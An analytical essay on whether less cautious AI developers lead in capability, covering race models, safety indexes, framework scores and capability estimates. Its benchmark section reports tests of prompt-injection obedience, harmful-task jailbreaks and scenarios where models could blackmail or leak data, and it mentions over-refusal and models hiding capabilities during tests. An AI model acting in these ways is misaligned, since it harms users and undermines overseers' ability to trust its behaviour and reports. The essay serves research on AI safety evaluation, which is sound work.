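# Do less safety-focused AI developers lead the frontier? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

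## What the claim says and what would count against it

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots, coding assistants and other software that works in ordinary language. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama and its successor Muse, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The group also includes DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. These developers differ in how much they do to make their models safe, and people who follow the industry often argue that those who spend less on safety gain capability or market position as a result. Testing this claim requires defining a few terms first.

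The frontier is the highest capability that any released general-purpose model has reached by a given date. A developer that finishes a stronger model but holds it back for testing does not advance the frontier, so a cautious company can lose its place there even if it is no less able to build strong models.

Caution means what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its models, giving up some time, money or features to do so. It is separate from what the developer publishes, because a company can publish almost nothing after months of testing or a long document after a few days. The usual document is a system card, or "model card", which is released with a model and reports how the developer tested it and what risks it found. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic's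 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour after a model is released, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, so they can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

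### Who holds the claim and who disputes it

Anthropic made one of the clearest statements of the claim in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026). It wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This belief affected what Anthropic would commit to. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not protect its models adequately before they reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged in the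 same passage that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was predicting the effect of a lone pause rather than claiming that careless developers already led.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts the claim more bluntly. It treats the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) as faster and easier when no one cares about safety, and says that those who discard safety "may get to ASI [artificial superintelligence] first". Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that people in the industry object to restraint on the grounds that a lab that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of the same argument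 to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing does not serve the racer's own interest, because people overestimate the prize and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. But it accepts that a racer gives up some safety in exchange for competitive advantage, so a reader could agree with the paper and still expect less careful developers to be ahead.

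*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that competition must reduce safety, since liability, incentives and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. If customers pay for reliability, some safety work earns back its cost.

Caution may also spread. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. A careful developer is at less of a disadvantage when its rivals take on the same burden. But Anthropic is describing its own influence here, and writing a framework is a much smaller burden than delaying a release.

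### Three versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending different propositions under the same words.

In the capability version of the claim, the least cautious developers lead in capability. If this is true, ranking developers by caution, as outside graders try to do, should give roughly the reverse of ranking them by their best released model. The claim would be false if the strongest models came mostly from the more cautious developers, and finding no relation between the two rankings would also count against it. Rankings from a single date are weak evidence because the lead can change within months. A single exception, such as a cautious developer in the lead or a careless one far behind, doesn't settle the question either.

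The market version concerns users and revenue. It predicts that customers move towards developers that release models sooner or whose models refuse fewer requests, and that a developer loses sales when it holds back a model or a feature. Evidence that careful developers grew at least as fast as less careful ones would count against it. The market version can be true even if the capability version is false, because a cheap or free model can attract many users without being the best, and the developer of the best model may sell it to very few people.

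The counterfactual version is harder to test. It holds that any given developer would have more capable models or a stronger market position if it were less cautious, with the same staff, chips and money. *Against racing to AGI* raises the separate question of whether the developer, or anyone else, would be better off overall. Rankings of developers can't confirm or refute the counterfactual version, because it compares a company with how that same company would have done with less caution. If it is true, safety testing should take up an appreciable part of the time separating rivals, and a developer that loosens its standards should do better than its own earlier trend. It would count against the claim if testing took days while the gaps between rivals were months, or if developers that cut corners lost more to bans, repairs and departing customers than they saved.

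The counterfactual version can be true while the capability version is false, and a small piece of arithmetic shows how.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known formal treatment of the subject is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains c as the speed at which a firm could develop the technology, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no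 precautions.

Take a careful team that chooses s = 0.6 and a careless one that chooses s = 0.1.

| | Careful team | Careless team | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities far apart | 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | Careful team |
| Capabilities close | 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | Careless team |

The careful team wins whenever its capability advantage exceeds its extra caution. The extra caution is 0.5 in both rows, so the careful team wins with an advantage of 0.8 and loses with an advantage of 0.2. In the upper row, the careless team would still lose, 1.2 to 1.4, even if it dropped its last precautions.

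If the careful team in the upper row also cut its safety to 0.1, its score would rise from 1.4 to 1.9 and its lead would grow from 0.3 to 0.8. Being less cautious would put it further ahead, as the counterfactual version of the claim says, even though the more cautious team is already in front. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the ranking that caution doesn't lower a team's score, or to infer from the lower score that the careless team must be winning.

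The safety levels in the table are assumed. Armstrong and colleagues then ask what levels the teams would choose. They use e, for enmity, to measure how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

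If there are n teams with enmity e between them, and each knows its own capability x but not the others', the equilibrium safety level is x / (en − e + 1), up to a ceiling of 1. With three teams and full enmity (e = 1), that is one third of capability. A team with capability 2.0 chooses a safety level of about 0.67, and a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.4. The stronger team is more cautious but still wins, because its capability minus its safety level is 1.33, compared with 0.8 for the weaker team. Stronger teams choose more safety because a team's lack of safety harms it only if it wins. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly endangers a victory it would have had. A weak team has less to lose by cutting safety because it is less likely to win.

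If all capabilities are public, the top team's safety depends on its lead over the second team (Δ) and the level of enmity between them (e). The top team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1. At that level, the second team could win only by cutting safety so far that winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader finish. With full enmity (e = 1) and the capabilities in the table's upper row, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. In the lower row the lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The more capable team stays ahead in the close race by cutting safety. In this model, close competition makes a careful developer less careful, and a comparison between companies may not show that change at all.

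The range of capability also matters. The paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and when μ is high, skimping on precautions helps a team little compared with skill. When five teams with full enmity know no team's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/5, which is 0.2 if μ is 1 and 0.8 if μ is 4. Applied to the actual industry, the model implies that the capability version of the claim depends on how much safety work delays developers, compared with the differences that chips, money and talent create.

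The model is not evidence that safety work slows a developer down. It subtracts safety from a team's score, so it assumes the counterfactual version of the claim is true. It also has one finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release a succession of systems and sell them alongside each other. The model does show that even if caution always slows a team down, the most capable team still wins in each of the equilibria above, and never by being the least careful.

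### What the newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

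Whether more resources per firm make AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they also make it more dangerous, but where there are few firms they make it safer, because a firm with more to spend can pay for safety alongside capability. Restricting resources, for instance by limiting access to computing power, can therefore reduce safety. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, presents this as a reason to combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The result also matters for the capability version of the claim. If more money increases both speed and safety, the richest developers could be both the most capable and the most cautious, even though money spent on safety cannot be spent on speed.

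How much a lone careful developer loses depends on how its rivals respond. In the Chicago model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety induces its competitors to slow down as well, and they may all end up better off. In Gan's model of three labs, if one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow down only part of the way to it. His calibration does suggest that slowing down causes a fairly small delay. Cutting the share of computing power used for capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an 18-month development period to 22.1 months, because the supply of chips keeps growing and the slower lab has more of them when it reaches the later stages. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they assume that computing power doubles every six months. He also describes a case in which no lab would lose its lead through restraint, because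 every lab would publish its capability findings immediately and none could get ahead, but actual releases are late and incomplete.

A developer's position may affect its caution, and not the other way round as assumed above. Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment. The risk of a disaster that affects both firms grows as the more advanced firm gets further beyond what safety research can handle. Both firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses, while the follower races to catch up. In that equilibrium, the follower is less cautious because it is behind.

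An experiment with human players provides weak evidence in the same direction. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The preregistered predictions failed, as players behaved no differently at 60 percent than at 90, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often and players who were ahead chose it less. This effect is fragile. In the full analysis,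 for rounds after both players had chosen safely, it was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's opening move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it).

Yet the winners in this experiment had, on average, played less safely than the losers. Falling behind made players take more risks, which helped them win. Both effects were possible because the rules gave both players the same speed for the same choice, so only their level of caution could separate them. AI companies, by contrast, start with very different amounts of computing power and money.

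## How a developer's caution can be measured

In the race model described above, the modeller assumes a value for each team's level of safety. Anyone comparing real companies has to estimate it from outside, largely from documents the companies wrote about themselves. They can have experts grade each company, score its safety framework against a checklist, test how its AI models behave, or measure how much staff, computing power and testing time it devotes to safety and how many releases it withholds. The last method comes closest to measuring caution, because caution means giving something up, but public figures for it are scarce.

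### Expert grades

The main example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

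| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed people, monitoring of internal use, safety research |
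| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, stance on regulation |

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from public system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports. FLI also e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains for an overall score.

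Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. Within a domain, each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One may care most about outside testing and another about the quality of the company's own tests. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody else can see how far the reviewers disagreed. Small gaps in the overall score therefore mean little, such as the 0.01 points by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

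The index also covers more than caution. Some of the indicators concern a company's opinions, such as whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, rather than precautions that take time and money, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still lose marks for its lobbying or military contracts.

Critics can object that such an index rewards disclosure, and FLI concedes much of this. It writes that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor safety practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful because it cannot check them. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey. A company that ignored it lost marks on that indicator and also gave the reviewers less information for judging the others.

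The current-harms domain offers a rough check on how much disclosure affects the grades. It relies heavily on outside benchmarks and reported incidents, so companies that disclose little should lose fewer marks there. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C- in this domain, which was better than their overall grades and put them above Meta. But xAI and Mistral failed it, and DeepSeek got a D-. Limited disclosure probably explains part of the low overall grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and less of those of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

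FLI can also reply that a company that has already done the testing can publish the results with little extra effort, and that outsiders shouldn't give credit for work they can't see. That is a fair rule for deciding whom to trust, but it is less suitable for testing whether caution makes a developer lose its lead, because a company that spent months on secret tests would be delayed by them and still get the same grade as a careless company.

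A second complaint is that the index accounts poorly for Chinese regulation. American developers tend to make voluntary public commitments, while Chinese developers must follow binding rules that require security assessments before release, filings about their algorithms and labels on generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. FLI acknowledges that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. Assessments submitted to a regulator do not have to be published, so reviewers could easily miss them.

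FLI tried to correct for this by giving the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. It also found that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risks or specified how to assess them. Complying with Chinese law is therefore weak evidence that a developer tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example. The rules seem to have raised the Chinese companies' grades, since FLI writes that the ratings of all three largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety.

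Mistral came last. It told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open-weight models, and some indicators do fit these badly, such as the one on stopping users from removing safeguards through further training. But testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take it back. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models and still scored higher than Mistral. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey.

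FLI chose its nine companies partly by their positions in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and partly to represent different regions. Most developers with weak models are therefore missing, whether they were careful or careless, so the correlation between caution and capability among the nine could differ a good deal from the correlation across the industry.

### Scored safety frameworks

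*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist of 65 criteria instead of general grades. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so around the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, an international meeting on AI safety. They did not assess system cards or research papers.

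Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, depending on how fully the framework covers it. One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the largest risk a company is willing to accept. To score well on it, a company must state its tolerance clearly for each kind of danger, for instance as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two colleagues checked all 780 scores for consistency. The criteria carry different weights, but the four groups they fall into count equally.

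| | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic scores 49 percent on governance and OpenAI 35, but their overall scores are only one point apart. Scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A framework combining the twelve companies' best provision on each criterion would still score only 54 percent.

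Anyone can check the scores, because the researchers published the passage and the reasoning behind each one. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total. The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent.

But Stelling and colleagues warn that published commitments may not reflect practice, since a company may do more or less than it writes down. They point to xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also don't judge whether a promised process is any good, so a company can earn marks for defining a threshold at which it will act, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

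The results depend on the decision to assess only frameworks. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, whereas AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Scores also go out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with version 3.0.

The biggest gap for testing the claim is that the checklist gives no score to Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are among the developers that people cite as examples of less caution. Mistral and Z.ai had promised a framework but not published one, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. FLI does grade these companies, but its framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two about a company is not independent confirmation.

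### Tests of model behaviour

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's cooperation, so they don't have to rely on what the developer discloses. They give the model dangerous requests or put it in situations that might tempt it to misbehave, then record what it does. The resulting score is hard to interpret.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. The paper tests up to 22 models from nine developers on these benchmarks, all released in 2024 or 2025, and measures capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

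Two of the benchmarks have scoring rules that can mislead. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

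AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, had the safest score in the group, 0.89 out of 1, but was among the weakest on GPQA. Incompetence may account for some of that safety score, but it does not explain everything, since Mistral Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

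The choice of benchmark also changes which developer looks careful. A Spearman correlation is +1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge (a Spearman correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The industry has only about seven to nine leading developers, so a strong correlation between their caution and their capability could also easily arise by chance.

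Wang and colleagues extended the group to 41 models from 12 developers and used two further tests to examine whether more capable models behave more safely. One test put each model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The other combined 50 forbidden requests with three known jailbreaks. Capability had no clear relation to avoiding blackmail and leaks across 40 models (correlation −0.16, 95 percent interval −0.54 to +0.22), but it was positively correlated with resisting jailbreaks across all 41 (+0.34, interval +0.03 to +0.60).

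Within single developers the pattern varied widely.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

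The more capable models behaved more safely on both tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less safely at Google, Meta and Mistral. Any single row is weak evidence, since four models in random order give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. But the table does not support the idea that models automatically behave more safely as they become more capable.

Developers also differed when their models were about equally capable. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar results on the knowledge tests, but scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on avoiding blackmail and leaks. The researchers also compared the seven developers with at least three models each, after adjusting for capability. They measured the difference between developers on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the developer accounts for all the remaining variation). It was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks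 and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time changed these figures but never brought them near zero.

These results come from an exploratory preprint by independent researchers, who planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one. They ran each model once per test, and knowledge tests may miss skills that matter for agents. Even so, gaps as wide as those between o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 suggest that something other than academic ability makes one developer's models behave better than another's.

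Differences in how models behave on these tests may reflect how much effort their developers put into safety, but the tests can't establish that, because they measure only the outcome. Two developers could put the same work into safety and get different results because one had better methods. A developer could also get good behaviour with little work by copying techniques that a rival spent years on, or by training its model on the outputs of a well-behaved one. Another could spend heavily on protecting its model from theft, or on checking whether it can help make weapons, without changing how the model answers forbidden requests.

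Crude safeguards can also raise a score. In a separate test using harmless requests that look dangerous, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 60 percent, while most models refused 15 percent or fewer. Refusing that often takes little skill, though it annoys users. Models may also behave differently during tests, and Stelling and colleagues list the concealment of dangerous capabilities among the problems that set AI apart from older high-risk industries.

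More fundamentally, a model's behaviour should not be treated here as a measure of its developer's safety effort. If customers pay for reliability, a link between safe models and high revenue would show that people buy good products, but not whether making the models safe slowed the developer down.

### Staff, compute, testing days and withheld releases

Measuring what a developer gives up for safety would answer that question more directly, because that is what the claim is about. It includes hours of work, computing power, delays and lost sales. In principle, the score is simply the total of these divided by the resources the company had available.

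Developers can rank differently depending on whether safety researchers are counted in total or as a share of staff. Suppose one developer has 100 safety researchers among 5,000 employees and another has 20 among 200. The larger company has five times as many, but they make up only 2 percent of its staff, compared with 10 percent at the smaller one. The total is more useful for judging how well a developer has tested a model, but the share is more useful for testing whether caution slows a developer down, because it shows how much of its staff the developer could have moved to capability research.

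Hardly anyone outside the companies can do this calculation. None of FLI's 37 indicators counts safety staff, computing power or days of testing. FLI did ask companies in its survey how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety, with separate counts for current products and longer-term research. Of the five companies that replied, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on jailbreaks, filters and other product safety. OpenAI listed its safety teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three said how many people worked on them.

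Even honestly reported figures would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to keep from doing harm, so one company might count that computing time as safety and another as product development. Large sums can also be a poor measure of caution. In its survey answer, OpenAI mentioned a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. That money is for curing diseases as well as making society resilient to AI, and a foundation's grants do not slow the development of the company's next model.

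The relevant measure of testing for this claim is how much it delays release, meaning how much earlier the model would have come out with less testing. Three weeks of testing causes no delay if engineers spend the same three weeks preparing the launch. Ten testers working for two days do as much work as one tester working for twenty, but they hold up the release for much less time.

Withheld releases are easier to see from outside, and holding back a finished product usually costs money. NDTV reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. That was Anthropic's decision, so it counts as caution. In June the US government barred the company from giving Mythos to foreigners, then lifted the ban on 30 June. Any sales lost because of the ban were a cost of regulation, not evidence of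 how careful Anthropic was. A company may also limit access partly because it is short of computing power. Counting withheld releases also favours developers at the frontier, because those whose models are too weak to be dangerous never have to make this choice.

### A composite that can be used

Each measure fails in a different way, so a better test of the claim would combine them, using rules written down in advance. It would score each developer on what it gave up for safety, the safety work that outsiders verified, and how its models behaved.

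One score would measure what a developer voluntarily did for safety at its own expense. It would count delays, dropped features and lost sales, plus the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety where it is known. Developers should get no credit for obeying a government order that also bound their rivals, or for holding back a product that wasn't ready. The score should compare what a developer did with the choices it actually faced, so that it doesn't favour developers at the frontier. A company that never had a dangerous model to withhold would have no score on that item, rather than a zero.

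The verification score would count actions that someone outside the company has confirmed, such as tests by external experts before release. It should account for how much access the testers had, who paid them, whether they could publish freely, and whether they tested the version that the public received. Google DeepMind told FLI that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and did not mention them in the model card summary. The score should also reflect when testing finished, since OpenAI reported that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Most scores would be low now, because FLI's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

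The behaviour score should come from several tests, with separate results for refusing, failing and complying, and for refusing harmless requests. It also has to allow for capability. The usual statistical method, which Wang and colleagues used to compare developers, predicts each model's safety from its capability and keeps only the part left over. That part is unrelated to capability by construction, so comparing it with capability would show little or no relationship even if safety and capability were related. For the capability version of the claim, it is better to include only harmful tasks whose harmless equivalents the model can complete. If a model can do the harmless version and doesn't do the harmful one, inability is an unlikely explanation. The statistical adjustment is still useful for the market version, where the question is whether safer models sell better or worse than equally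 capable ones.

Missing information should widen a developer's score instead of counting as zero. Wang and colleagues did this on InjecAgent, where Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers to only 116 of 300 items. They calculated its score once as if every unusable answer had been safe and once as if every one had been a successful attack, which gave a range from 12 to 74 percent. The same method works for companies. Take two developers with scores between 0 and 1, where nobody outside has examined the second one's safety work:

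| | Cost | Verified work | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Developer B, if its models behave badly | 0.5 | unknown | 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Developer B, if its models behave well | 0.5 | unknown | 0.7 | 0.40 to 0.73 |

In the first case, A is more cautious whatever B did in private. In the second, nobody can tell which developer is more cautious, and ranking A first would reward disclosure rather than caution. Many comparisons involving companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral would probably be inconclusive for this reason.

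Researchers would also need to fix the weights and scores before they knew which companies had gained or lost ground. Reviewers who know which company is ahead may judge its safety work more kindly or more harshly, and anyone who chooses the weights afterwards can usually find a set that supports their view. Early scores also help separate the causes of success from its effects. If a company takes the lead in 2026 and then hires a large safety team, a 2027 score would make caution look like a cause of the lead. A 2024 score would avoid that mistake, but companies that were already rich and ahead in 2024 could afford more safety work then, so some of the problem would remain.

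Nobody has recorded such a composite for the period since 2023. The nearest substitutes are the older editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute graded six companies in November 2024 and published further editions in July and December 2025. Those grades have all the weaknesses described above, but reviewers gave them before the 2026 releases and so could not have adjusted them to fit that year's results.

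## How leadership at the frontier can be measured

There is more public evidence of leadership than of caution, because outsiders can test released models and companies often announce their sales. But different measures can point to different leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second in two of eight subject rankings by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. OpenAI ranked tenth on Arena's text leaderboard, where the public votes for the answers they prefer.

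### Item response models and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A capability index gives each model one score, computed from its results on many benchmarks. A plain average of percentages works badly because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. Psychologists solved a similar problem for school exams with item response theory, which estimates student ability and question difficulty together.

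The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a simple version of this theory. CAISI (2026) applied it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that it tested in April 2026. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

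A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in θ. CAISI scales its scores so that an additional 200 points triples the odds, so one unit of θ equals about 182 points.

CAISI estimates each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together, by finding the values that best fit all the models' task results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. Using data covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, with margins of error just under 30 points.

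Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task, and GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, has about 12.5 times. The practical effect depends on how hard the task is.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 10% | 25% | 58% |
| Medium task | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Easy task | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

All three models score about the same on the easy task, so a benchmark full of such tasks hides most of the gap between them. This happened with several of the nine benchmarks on which CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

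| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
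| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests (average) | Competition problems | 98% | 94% | 96% |

### How a score becomes a lag in months

The capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model of equal capability. To measure it, CAISI plots the scores of the best released American and Chinese models against their release dates and finds when the American models were at the new Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was about eight months, the time since the release of GPT-5, which performed about as well. In *Prediction*, Dborin describes the same method for comparing open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

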